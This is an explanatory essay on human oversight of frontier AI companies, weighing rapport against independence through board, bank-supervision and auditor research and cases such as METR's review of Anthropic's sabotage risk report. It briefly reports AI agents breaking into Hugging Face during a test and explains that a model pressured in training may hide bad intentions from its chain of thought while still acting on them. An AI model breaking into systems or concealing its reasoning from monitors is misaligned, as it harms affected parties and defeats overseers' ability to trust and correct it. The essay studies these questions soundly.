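# Rapport versus independence in people tasked with overseeing powerful AI

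## The people who oversee AI developers and the conflict in their position

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable AI models. *Overseers* are people whose job is to check an AI developer's decisions and object when needed. Some work for the company, such as researchers who test a model for dangerous abilities before its release. Others sit on its board or work for a nonprofit or a government office.

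Much of what matters about a new AI model never leaves the company that builds it, including how the training went, which test results worried people, and what a manager replied when someone suggested waiting. The skill to ask good questions is mostly there too, since most safety expertise "resides inside the companies building the models", according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). Overseers therefore learn a great deal from people who choose to tell them things, and people talk more freely to someone they trust. But an overseer who has spent a year earning that trust may find it hard to write a report that delays a launch. The company can also usually withdraw the access it has given.

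### Who the overseers are

Five groups do this work. They differ most in who can dismiss them and in how much they see. Charters and contracts vary, but the usual pattern looks like this:

| Overseer | Who appoints them | Who can remove them | What they can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety staff | The company's managers | The same managers | Usually the most: unreleased models, internal discussion, colleagues' doubts |
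| Directors and trustees | Shareholders, or a nonprofit or trust with the right to choose | Whoever holds that right, under the company's charter | What executives put before them, and what they have the time and authority to demand |
| Embedded evaluators | Their own organisation, with the company's agreement | Their own organisation; the company can usually end their access | Close to what an employee sees, within agreed limits |
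| Ombudspersons | The company's leaders or board | The same leaders or board | What people tell them in confidence |
| Government examiners | A public agency | The agency and the politicians above it | What the law entitles them to, or what the company volunteers |

Safety staff see a lot but have little protection, because the managers whose plans they question also decide their pay and promotion. Directors, by contrast, can dismiss a chief executive, but they depend on executives for most of what they read. Some AI companies also have another body above or alongside the directors. OpenAI has a nonprofit foundation with its own board, and Anthropic set up a trust to choose some of its directors.

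An *embedded evaluator* is a member of an outside organisation who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Earlier outside reviewers had less access. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, the company gave METR some existing internal materials, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. A reviewer in that position learns what the company provides, while an embedded evaluator can also come across things that nobody thought to ask about.

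An *ombudsperson* is a neutral person who hears concerns in confidence and raises them with leaders, outside the normal chain of command. Ombudspersons depend on trust more than anyone else in the table, because they may not know about a problem until someone tells them.

Banking and nuclear regulators station officials permanently at the firms they supervise. The nearest US counterpart for AI is a small office in the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which tests models that companies volunteer. NIST, the federal standards institute that houses CAISSI, reported in 2026 that the office had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers often gave its testers versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

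The centre's standing is much less secure than its access. Tom's Hardware reported that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the director's job after four days. His successor resigned within months. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials also said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report of a plan to transfer three senior officials there. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think that being nearer the president could bring it prominence and perhaps money.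 Outsiders also have little to check the government's work against. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that the White House planned to share its method for vetting unreleased models only with a select group of companies. A government examiner may therefore need protection from political superiors as much as from the company being examined.

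### Access, rapport and independence

*Access* is an overseer's ability to examine documents and systems, attend meetings and question staff. *Rapport* is a working relationship of trust and goodwill between an overseer and the people they oversee. A contract can give an evaluator access to thousands of internal documents, but the evaluator needs some rapport with an engineer to learn which ones are worth reading.

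*Independence of mind* is the ability to reach and state a judgement unaffected by ties, pay or fear of consequences. An overseer who privately concludes that a model is unsafe and then softens the report has lost that independence. Outsiders cannot observe a state of mind, so professions that depend on trust also ask for *independence in appearance*, which is freedom from ties that would lead a reasonable outsider to doubt a person's judgement.

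A dispute arose in September 2026 over the independence of METR, which had investigated an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that critics had singled out people at METR for their ties to the companies they would be policing. One of the lead outside investigators was married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, and an Anthropic employee had just left to work at METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from the leading AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials defended such ties more broadly, arguing that the research community has always been small and that people who have worked at the companies are well placed to judge the models.

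Curi reported no evidence that these ties changed the findings. That only partly answers the concern about independence in appearance, because doubt about an investigator can weaken a report regardless of its contents. The broader defence also has some merit, because a rule that barred everyone with a friend, spouse or former employer in the industry would exclude many of the people able to do the work.

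An overseer is *captured* when they serve the interests or share the outlook of the people they oversee. A shared outlook is probably harder to detect, because an overseer who trades a favourable report for a job knows that something is wrong, while one who has come to see every risk the way the company does may feel independent and sincerely say so.

The difficulty is much older than AI. Sherman Kent, a historian who had worked in US wartime intelligence and later ran the CIA's office for national estimates, described it in *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* (1949). He wrote that intelligence must be "close enough to policy, plans, and operations" to get the guidance it needs, but not "so close that it loses its objectivity and integrity of judgment". Kent's analysts had an advantage over AI overseers because they studied foreign governments and reported to their own, so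 the people they might be tempted to please were not the people they studied. When someone oversees an AI company, the company is the subject of the report, the main source for it and often its first reader.

### How closeness can help and then hurt

A small calculation with invented numbers shows why the best overseer may be neither the closest to the company nor the most distant from it. The share of a company's serious problems that an overseer challenges is the share they see multiplied by the share of those they object to.

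| Overseer | Problems seen | Objected to, once seen | Problems challenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Close | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Very close | 90% | 20% | 18% |

The distant overseer has little fear of objecting but misses most of what goes on, while the very close one sees almost everything and lets most of it pass. Moving closer is worthwhile as long as the share seen grows by a larger factor than willingness to object shrinks. Between the first row and the second, the share seen grows 2.7-fold and willingness to object falls by a factor of 1.8, so the move is worthwhile. The next step increases the share seen by only an eighth and cuts willingness to object by a factor of 2.5.

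With different invented numbers, a different distance would be best, and with some of them the distant overseer would do best. The calculation also treats all problems as equally serious and equally easy to find, which favors the distant overseer. If a company guards its worst problems most closely, the 30% seen from outside may include none of them. Similarly, the very close overseer may still object only to things that are easy to fix.

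The table leaves out a third factor, influence. An objection protects people only if it changes a decision, so the share challenged should also be multiplied by the share of objections on which the company acts. The distant overseer would then rank above the close one if the company acted on the close overseer's objections less than about two thirds as often as on the distant overseer's. It's hard to say in general which of them would have more influence. A colleague can raise a problem early, in the right meeting, while an outsider who is free to publish can make the problem harder for the company to ignore.

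### Effective challenge

US bank regulators combined similar factors after banks had come to rely on mathematical models to value assets, approve loans and set aside capital. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, made "effective challenge" its guiding principle, which it defined as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and produce appropriate changes. Those models were quantitative tools for turning data into estimates, very different from today's AI agents, but the idea applies easily to AI developers. *Effective challenge* of an AI developer is informed, critical review by people with the incentive, competence and influence to change a decision.

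*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), explains what each condition depends on. Incentives to challenge a model are stronger when the challengers are more separate from the people who build it, and when pay and company culture support such challenge. Competence means the technical knowledge to analyse and criticise the work. Influence comes from explicit authority, stature within the organisation and the backing of senior management. Training slides from the St. Louis Fed, one of the Federal Reserve's regional banks, add that independence on an organisational chart "does not suffice", and that competence includes knowing the line of business as well as the mathematics.

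All three conditions have to hold at once, but they conflict. Separation from the company strengthens the incentive to object, but knowledge of the business and stature are easiest to gain from inside it. Formal authority doesn't guarantee that an overseer's decision will stand. OpenAI's directors used their authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

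The Federal Reserve and OCC also warned that business managers who use a model are less likely to question a result that works to their advantage, and may think the risk is low simply because the results have looked good. The Federal Reserve still accepted that developers and users may do some of the checking most effectively, as long as an independent party reviews that work critically and carries out further checks.

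On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced SR 11-7. The regulators kept effective challenge but reworded it to require expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the organisational standing and influence to bring about change. They removed "incentives" from the definition, though they still mention misaligned incentives in a passage on conflicts of interest. They also wrote that the quality of a review depends on its rigour rather than on the structure of the risk department, which places less emphasis on separation than the 2011 guidance did.

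Under the revised guidance, banks will not face supervisory criticism solely for departing from it, although regulators can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices. The Federal Reserve also left generative and agentic AI out of its scope, calling such models "novel and rapidly evolving", so the guidance does not cover a bank's own use of a chatbot. The principle of effective challenge is therefore useful as a test of whether an overseer can do the job, but it has never been a rule for AI developers.

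### Why the question became urgent in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Later that month METR set out the questions that a thorough outside investigation of such behaviour should answer, and the access it might require. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all wanted independent scrutiny of the most advanced models before release. In September company heads pledged to embed outside evaluators in their firms. OpenAI also wanted Congress to act, and Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. The White House preferred the industry to police itself. On 29 September it published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google,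 Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). Duball described a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the administration met the companies again. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each of the six companies has until 31 December 2026, less than a month after that meeting, to set up its own team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor of its choice. Each will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors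 have no deadline for finishing their work.

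## What good working relationships let an overseer learn

### Why people hold information back

Suppose an engineer at an AI company notices that a safety test used a slightly older version of the model the company is about to release. The difference probably doesn't matter. An overseer who hears about it could help the engineer decide whether to repeat the test, but could also delay the release or describe the mistake in a report that the engineer's manager will read. The engineer risks very little by saying nothing, and doesn't have to lie, because if the overseer asks whether the company ran the test, the engineer can truthfully say yes.

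An overseer with wide access might find a mismatch between two version numbers in the records, but only by thinking to compare them. Usually someone has to volunteer the information. People are more willing to do that when the overseer has responded to earlier, smaller admissions by checking the facts and reacting proportionately, because they can then expect a repeated test rather than an accusation.

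Staff may feel confident speaking openly to an overseer because the overseer is fair or because the overseer is lenient. A fair overseer listens calmly but still stops a release if a reported problem turns out to be serious, while a lenient one lets the release go ahead. Staff will tell either of them more than they would tell an overseer they fear, so their openness doesn't prove that the overseer is doing the job well.

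Researchers who probe AI models risk legal threats and the loss of their access, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). Outside evaluators therefore worry that asking a company for an awkward fact will end the arrangement, while the company worries about what they will do with it.

### The friendly-boards model

Economists have studied this problem mostly in company boards, whose directors both advise the chief executive and keep a check on them. Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, modelled what happens when the same board does both jobs. In outline, the model has four steps:

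1. Shareholders choose how independent the board will be.
2. The chief executive, who knows more than the directors about the company's options, decides whether to share that knowledge.
3. The board decides how closely to monitor. Closer monitoring makes it more likely that the board will overrule the executive, and a board that has the executive's information monitors more closely.
4. The board gives what advice it can, and whoever has control chooses the project.

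The executive wants the company to do well but also wants things that shareholders don't, such as a larger company or a favourite project. Sharing information brings better advice, and it also raises the chance of losing control of the decision. In simplified form, the executive discloses when

A > (p₁ − p₀) × L

Here A is the value the executive puts on the board's advice, and L is what the executive loses if overruled. The board overrules the executive with probability p₁ if it is informed and p₀ if it isn't. A more independent board monitors more strictly, which widens the gap between p₁ and p₀. Beyond some level of independence, the right-hand side exceeds A and the executive stops sharing information with the board.

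An example with invented numbers shows why shareholders might then prefer a friendlier board, meaning one more reluctant to act against the executive. Suppose the company is worth 100 if the executive decides alone. Good advice adds 8. Overruling the executive adds 20 if the board is informed, but only 5 if it is guessing. The executive values the advice at 3 and loses 10 when overruled.

| Board | Chance of overruling, if informed | Chance of overruling, if uninformed | Cost to the executive of disclosing | Executive discloses? | Company's expected value |
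|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 10% | 5% | 0.5 | Yes | 110 |
| Moderately independent | 30% | 10% | 2 | Yes | 114 |
| Very independent | 60% | 20% | 4 | No | 101 |

Some independence helps, because the moderately independent board corrects more bad decisions than the friendly one and the executive still talks to it. The very independent board gets neither the information nor the chance to give advice, and it does worse than a board that hardly ever objects. The executive decides how much the board sees after judging how strict it will probably be, whereas in the earlier calculation of problems seen and challenged, the overseer's distance from the company determined how much they saw.

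The result depends on the executive being free to stay silent. If a law or contract could force disclosure, the very independent board would be worth 120 in this example, more than either of the others. The same would happen if the executive valued the board's advice at 5 rather than 3, because the advice would then be worth more than the 4 the executive loses by disclosing. So a strict overseer can hear as much as a lenient one by being more useful to the people who hold the information.

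An overseer with nothing to offer is in a much weaker position. When A is zero, the executive gains nothing by talking to a board that would be even slightly more likely to intervene as a result. This is a difficulty in applying the board model to AI, because developers have little reason to volunteer a weakness to an evaluator who only passes or fails their system, though they have more reason if the evaluator can also explain a strange test result.

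Friendliness also stops being an advantage when the executive's plans are bad enough and the board can recognise that without help. In the example, the very independent board would do better than the friendly one if overruling the executive added more than 80, however little the board knew. A safety overseer may be in this position if the danger is severe and visible from outside.

The model also assumes that whatever the executive discloses is true, and it defines success as the company's value to shareholders. Shareholders benefit from nearly all good advice to a chief executive. The public, on whose behalf many AI overseers work, benefits mainly from advice that makes the company safer, and could lose from advice that helps it release a risky AI system sooner. The board that is best for shareholders could therefore be too friendly to the executive to serve the public well.

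Adams and Ferreira also compared single boards with dual systems, like Germany's, in which one board manages and another supervises. Separating these jobs should make it safer for an executive to ask for advice, as long as the advisers don't pass on what they hear. But the supervisors may then know less, so the separation only partly solves the problem.

### Tests on company boards

Comparing companies that have many independent directors with companies that have few provides little evidence about whether those directors help. A company in trouble may appoint independent directors to reassure investors, which would make independence look harmful.

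In *When are outside directors effective?*, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) got round this by studying rules that forced some US companies to change their boards. Between 1999 and 2003, stock exchanges and Congress required fully independent audit committees, and the exchanges then required independent majorities on boards. The researchers compared companies that did not meet the requirements in 2000 with companies that already did, and followed both groups until 2005. Because the rules had prompted the new appointments, the companies' own troubles were unlikely to explain what followed.

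They also scored each company on how hard it was for outsiders to understand. The score combined the number of financial analysts who forecast its earnings, how much those analysts disagreed, and how wrong they turned out to be. Across all companies, adding independent directors made no clear difference. But the average concealed opposite effects, which Tung (2011), in *The Puzzle of Independent Directors*, sets out for a 10% increase in the share of independent directors:

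| Measure of performance | Quarter of companies easiest to understand | Quarter hardest to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | 1.3% higher | 1.7% lower |
| Market value relative to the cost of replacing assets | 8.1% higher | 15.8% lower |
| Annual stock return | 3.8% higher | 2.4% lower |

The scores are a rough guide to what directors know. Tung points out that directors have much better access than analysts do, so a board may understand a company that baffles analysts. Companies can also influence their scores by giving analysts better or worse guidance.

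The study doesn't show executives keeping secrets from strict directors either, since a company may be hard to understand just because its business is complicated. The researchers also found that directors' expertise had no significant effect on performance, which Tung takes as a sign that monitoring matters more than advice. That doesn't fit well with the friendly-boards model, in which much of the harm comes from lost advice.

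A more modest conclusion holds up well: independent people do poorly when it's hard for them to learn what is going on. AI developers would probably be among the hardest companies to understand, but they become easier to understand when they open their records and systems to an independent overseer. The finding is therefore a better argument for giving independent overseers more access than for appointing friendlier ones.

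Schmidt's *Costs and benefits of friendly boards during mergers and acquisitions* (2015) tested the friendly-boards theory more directly. Takeovers are a good test because the board has to approve them, its advice can improve them, and some chief executives pursue them for the wrong reasons. An earlier version, Schmidt's dissertation *Costs and benefits of "friendly" boards during mergers and acquisitions* (2009), examined 7,154 deals between 1994 and 2006. It counted a board as friendly if the chief executive and a director had a social tie, such as through the same club or charity, or had MBAs from the same school within a year of each other. It then measured how the buyer's share price moved, relative to what was expected, around each deal's announcement.

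Schmidt sorted the buyers using two indices. One estimated how much the chief executive needed watching, and was higher if, for example, the company had a lot of spare cash or the executive was hard to dislodge. The other estimated how much the board's advice was worth, and was higher if the company was complex or the executive inexperienced. Social ties lowered announcement returns by 1.38 percentage points among buyers with an above-median need for monitoring, and raised them by 1.91 points among those with an above-median need for advice. Both effects are large compared with the average return across all deals, which was 0.61%.

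The pattern also appeared in the deals with the largest losses and gains. In deals that cost the buyer's shareholders more than $1 billion between 1998 and 2001, 64% of the chief executives had a social tie to the board, compared with 31% in all deals of that period. But about 58% also had such ties in deals that gained shareholders more than $1 billion.

These results match the theory's prediction that friendliness helps in some companies and harms in others, but they are weaker evidence about why. Schmidt couldn't observe what executives told their directors, and companies with well-connected boards may differ in ways that his statistical controls missed. Share prices around an announcement also reflect investors' expectations of a deal, which are sometimes wrong.

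An AI developer deciding whether to release a powerful model probably scores high on both of Schmidt's indexes, the need for advice and the need for monitoring. The decision is complicated enough for good advice to be valuable, and commercial pressure gives executives reasons to go ahead when they shouldn't. In the dissertation, the benefit from social ties was largest, at just over 2 percentage points, where the need for advice was high but the need for monitoring was low, and few people would describe a leading AI company that way.

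### Banks whose supervisors moved away

The studies of boards measure friendship or independence and give only indirect evidence of what directors learned. Research on bank supervision instead examines what happened when supervisors moved further from the banks they supervised.

The OCC, which supervises US national banks, does most of its daily work from field offices around the country. Examiners who work near a bank can visit more often and learn things its accounts don't show, such as how careful its managers are. Economists call this soft information. Examiners who work nearby may also become too close to the bankers. If that were the main effect of working nearby, banks should become safer when a local office shuts and a more distant one takes over.

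Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021), in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, found the opposite. After an office closed, the banks it had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more and lent more than similar banks in the same place at the same time, which increased their risk of failure. The researchers used old internal telephone directories to work out when offices opened and closed between 1984 and 2014.

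Their summary of an earlier draft, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks’ Risk Taking?* (2017), reports the size of some effects. The ratio of core capital, a bank's main cushion against losses, to total assets fell by 3.7% relative to unaffected banks in the same metropolitan area. A ratio of 8%, for example, would have fallen to about 7.7%. Dividends rose by 10% more than at unaffected banks, which suggests that managers chose to run down the cushion rather than losing it through bad luck. Bank failures rose two to three years later. The effects were stronger where the closure had lengthened the drive between the bank and its supervisor.

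The OCC tended to close small offices and merge them into a larger neighbour when banking activity near the larger office had declined. The reason for a closure therefore usually lay outside the area that lost its office, which makes the comparison more convincing.

Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage (2024) reached the same answer with different data in *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*. They studied office closures by all three federal bank regulators between 2002 and 2013, focusing on small community banks and comparing banks in the same county that answered to different offices. Banks that lost their nearby office increased lending by 6–10%, particularly in riskier areas such as commercial property. They also set aside less money for bad loans, and did so later than they should have. Banks that lost their office before the financial crisis of 2008–09 were more likely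 to fail during it.

Lim and colleagues also found that the affected banks earned less for the risks they took, and suggest that nearby supervisors had been giving small banks useful advice, for instance about new risks and technologies. In the friendly-boards model, too, the people under supervision gain from the relationship, though the banks' advisers were government officials with legal powers.

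Neither study measured rapport, and distance may have mattered for other reasons. Bankers may have behaved better when an examiner could easily drop in. When an office closes, a bank may also lose examiners who have known it for years. Lim and colleagues mention separate research on a regulator's move from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983, when most of the examiners quit and the institutions they had supervised became riskier.

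Some nearby examiners may still have been too lenient, since the studies estimate only the net effect of closeness, which on average was better supervision. US bank examiners also have powers that most AI overseers lack. A bank can't cancel an inspection because it disliked the last one, so its supervisors can be close to it without depending on its goodwill.

### How risk managers become influential

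An overseer who learns about a problem still has to persuade someone to act on it. Matthew Hall, Anette Mikes and Yuval Millo studied how risk managers do this in a 2015 article, *How do risk managers become influential?*, based on five years of fieldwork at two British banks. They looked at how the managers built personal connections with decision-makers and how the managers made and adapted tools, such as reports and risk models, for others to use.

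The three had described the same banks, under the invented names Saxon and Anglo, in Harvard Business Review in 2013. The two risk teams had similar formal standing, but Saxon's took part in important work throughout the bank, while Anglo's had little visibility outside its own specialism. They attributed the difference to several habits. Saxon's risk managers looked for new places where their expertise could help, built tools that spread it, learned from colleagues in other departments, and explained technical results in person to people who had to act on them. Anglo's team was good at only some of these things.

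These habits give an overseer information as well as influence. A risk manager who designs a report with a lending team has to ask how the team makes decisions, and will hear about exceptions and doubts that a finished form would leave out. The report then gives both sides a reason to keep meeting. A safety researcher at an AI company might do something similar by helping engineers build a test they want to run for their own purposes.

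The fieldwork covered only two banks, and risk managers can gain influence without having good judgement. They could become popular by making tools that help colleagues justify what they already wanted to do. The fieldwork is more useful as an account of how specialists get included in decisions than as evidence that including them made the banks safer.

### METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's risk report

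METR's work with Anthropic in 2025 shows how cooperation can reveal something the company didn't know. Anthropic wrote a report assessing the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might sabotage people's work, and METR reviewed it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) includes an appendix on how the two organisations worked together.

Anthropic shared a draft with a small METR team on 20 August, and the team could discuss it with Anthropic's staff in a joint Slack channel. METR then sent a checklist of the assumptions its assessment would depend on and asked the company to confirm or correct each one. One concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which overseers read for signs of bad intentions. If training has penalised a model for writing down such intentions, it may have learned to leave them out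 while still acting on them.

Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for more detail, the company looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR's follow-up question helped people inside Anthropic notice that they had misunderstood how their own training methods worked in this respect.

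The first answer was wrong, though it may have been an honest mistake. If a hostile reviewer had asked the same question, the company might have defended that answer instead of investigating it. It probably also helped that the review could still change Anthropic's report, so a correction improved the report rather than embarrassing the company after publication.

METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, so that it could compare their accounts with what managers had told it. Anthropic invited volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By publication METR had interviewed only one person, which is a very small check on a company of that size. That person's account was broadly consistent with the company's answers.

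METR could not directly verify other claims, including Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It had to assume good faith for many answers, and its methods would not have reliably caught a developer determined to game the review. Anthropic also had the right to review METR's text before publication under a nondisclosure agreement, though Anthropic made no changes.

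An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 and 3. Anthropic had addressed many of the original points, which is what a useful review should achieve. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a reviewer dropped criticisms because they were addressed or because the reviewer was talked out of them. METR published both counts and its remaining disagreements, which at least lets readers ask which happened.

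### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's directors had far more formal power than METR, as their brief removal of Sam Altman showed. Three of the six worked at OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, did not. When the board announced the removal on 17 November 2023, it said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it.

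Toner gave examples on The TED AI Show podcast in May 2024. She said the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had not told directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it practically impossible for the board to know how well those processes were working.

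OpenAI's later leadership disputed this account. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for the company, examining more than 30,000 documents and interviewing dozens of people. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It concluded that the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that they had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for him to answer their concerns. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, wrote in The Economist that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming".

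Sutskever testified on 1 October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that the independent directors had asked him for evidence and that he had sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Many of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. He kept the memo from Altman because he feared that Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. Sutskever also said that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited until a majority of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman.

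In the friendly-boards model, a chief executive withholds information from a board that is too strict. Sutskever's testimony describes a senior employee withholding it from a board that seemed too close to the chief executive. The chief executive is the only informant in the model, but an overseer in a real company has many possible informants. A good relationship with the person in charge can discourage the others from speaking.

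The testimony also shows how narrow the directors' sources were. Sutskever admitted that some of his claims came from second-hand accounts he had not checked with the people involved. Secrecy protected the directors' sources, but it also kept the directors from testing what they were told. The board had the authority to make the decision, but when employees and investors demanded reasons for the dismissal, it had little evidence it was ready to show them.

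## How personal ties and payment change what overseers report

### Three ways a report can soften

Suppose the engineer who noticed the wrong model version does tell the overseer, who must then decide whether the mismatch is serious enough to delay the release. The evidence doesn't settle the question, because the two versions are similar and nobody has repeated the test. An overseer who likes the engineer, or whose contract is up for renewal, could reach a lenient conclusion in several ways.

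The overseer may try to be fair but unconsciously look harder for flaws in the worrying evidence than in the reassuring evidence. The overseer may identify with the company's staff and have adopted their sense of which problems are worth raising. Or the overseer may think the mismatch is serious but describe it more mildly for fear of losing the work.

The report could look the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. A frightened overseer already knows what an honest report would contain, so a secure income might be enough for them to write one. A biased overseer would write the same mild report even with a secure income. An overseer who identifies with the staff probably needs a colleague without that tie to look at the evidence too.

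Much of the research concerns auditors who check companies' accounts. US law requires publicly traded companies to have an independent auditor, but each company hires and pays its own. Auditors use the term *familiarity threat* for the risk that a long or close relationship makes a reviewer too accepting.

### How honest auditors drift

After accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other US companies, many people looked for corrupt auditors to blame. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argued that most auditors who approve misleading accounts never decide to be dishonest. Pressures to slant their conclusions build up gradually and they mostly don't notice, a process the researchers called *moral seduction*. Their example takes four years:

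1. The auditor lets through an accounting practice at the edge of what the rules allow.
2. The client goes slightly past the edge. The auditor feels a need to justify last year's decision and looks away.
3. The client's accounts now clearly break the rules. The auditor approves them to avoid admitting two years of mistakes, and hopes the client will fix the problem before the next audit.
4. The auditor and the client are both hiding what they did.

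By the third year, the auditor in the example would certainly lose income and standing by reporting honestly, while staying silent brings only a chance of a worse loss later. People who face that choice tend to take the risk. The auditor starts with a debatable judgement and ends up afraid, so unconscious bias in one year can create the fear that distorts reports in later years.

Two features of auditing make the first step easy. Auditors approve or reject figures that someone else has prepared, and people are readier to accept another person's biased proposal than to make one themselves. Auditors also answer mainly to clients and superiors whose wishes they know, which encourages them to look for reasons to agree. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic had the first feature, because it started from the company's draft.

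The four-year sequence is a hypothesis about how auditors such as Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron, came to approve such accounts. It is hard to test on a single case, because neither an unconsciously biased auditor nor a good one would leave an incriminating memo. When US regulators considered limits on auditors' consulting work in 2000, the industry pointed out that nobody had shown that such work had tainted a single audit. Moore and colleagues answered that showing this is nearly as hard as proving that smoking caused a particular smoker's cancer. That is a fair answer, but researchers established the danger of smoking by comparing many smokers with many non-smokers, and the case against auditors needs similar comparisons.

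### An experiment with working auditors

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms five short cases about questions that accounting rules don't clearly settle, such as whether a company should count revenue now or later. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor. The others read that they worked for an outside investor considering buying into the company. The cases were hypothetical, so no client could reward or punish anyone for the answers.

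Auditors who imagined working for the company approved 29% of its accounts on average, and those who imagined working for the investor approved 21%. The difference was modest but statistically significant (p = 0.037). When the auditors chose their own figures, those on the company's side were again more generous, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Approval was low in both groups, partly because the researchers had made the accounts aggressive. The auditors also had unusual reasons to be careful. They had all recently moved from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title. A single sentence about who had hired them still affected their answers. Fear of losing a client can't easily explain this effect, although auditors used to pleasing clients may have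 answered as they would at work.

The researchers then ran two more experiments to try to separate the effect of money from the effect of being on someone's side. In each, 112 members of the public dealt with the sale of one company in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. After advising their clients, the agents privately gave the researchers their own estimate of the company's value. They could earn a bonus if it came close to $14 million, the value chosen by a panel of accounting and finance professors. Agents who had knowingly skewed their advice to please their clients therefore had a reason to give their real estimate.

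In one experiment, sellers' agents privately valued a company at $17.6 million on average, while buyers' agents valued it at $9.8 million. When asked how much their roles had affected their valuations, sellers' agents estimated that theirs had added about $0.9 million, and buyers' agents that theirs had subtracted about $0.1 million. Together, these estimates accounted for only about $1 million of the nearly $8 million gap. Some agents were paid a flat fee, some received a share of the client's gains, and some had the chance of further work, but these differences had no significant effect on their private valuations.

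In the other experiment, everyone earned a flat fee and the researchers varied the relationship. Some agents never met their client, some sat next to the client but exchanged only paperwork, and some first chatted with the client for a few minutes about home towns and hobbies. The two sides still disagreed ($16.5 million versus $11.3 million), and the type of relationship again made no significant difference.

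Money and friendship may still matter. Each experiment had only 56 agents across six conditions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect, and a short chat is a poor substitute for years of working together. But the experiments show that taking a side can be enough to distort a private judgement, and that a reward for accuracy may come too late to correct it. An overseer who helps a company write its argument that a model is safe, and then has to judge that argument, is in much the same position as these agents.

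### Old classmates and familiar factories

Ties outside the laboratory last longer, but they are harder to study because auditors and clients aren't paired at random. In *Do school ties between auditors and client executives influence audit outcomes?*, Guan, Su and colleagues (2016) studied a tie that usually forms long before an audit. They used hand-collected data on auditors in China to identify those who had attended the same university as their client's executives.

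These auditors were more likely to give a favourable opinion, especially when the client was in financial distress. That alone wouldn't prove that they were too lenient, because executives might tell a fellow graduate more, as the friendly-boards model suggests, and the auditor might then have good reasons to be reassured. But accounts approved by better-informed auditors should have held up better, and these companies were more likely to revise their reported earnings downward later. They also made more use of discretionary accruals, accounting entries that depend heavily on managers' judgement and can make profits look better than they are. Investors reacted less to these companies' earnings announcements, which suggests that they trusted the figures less.

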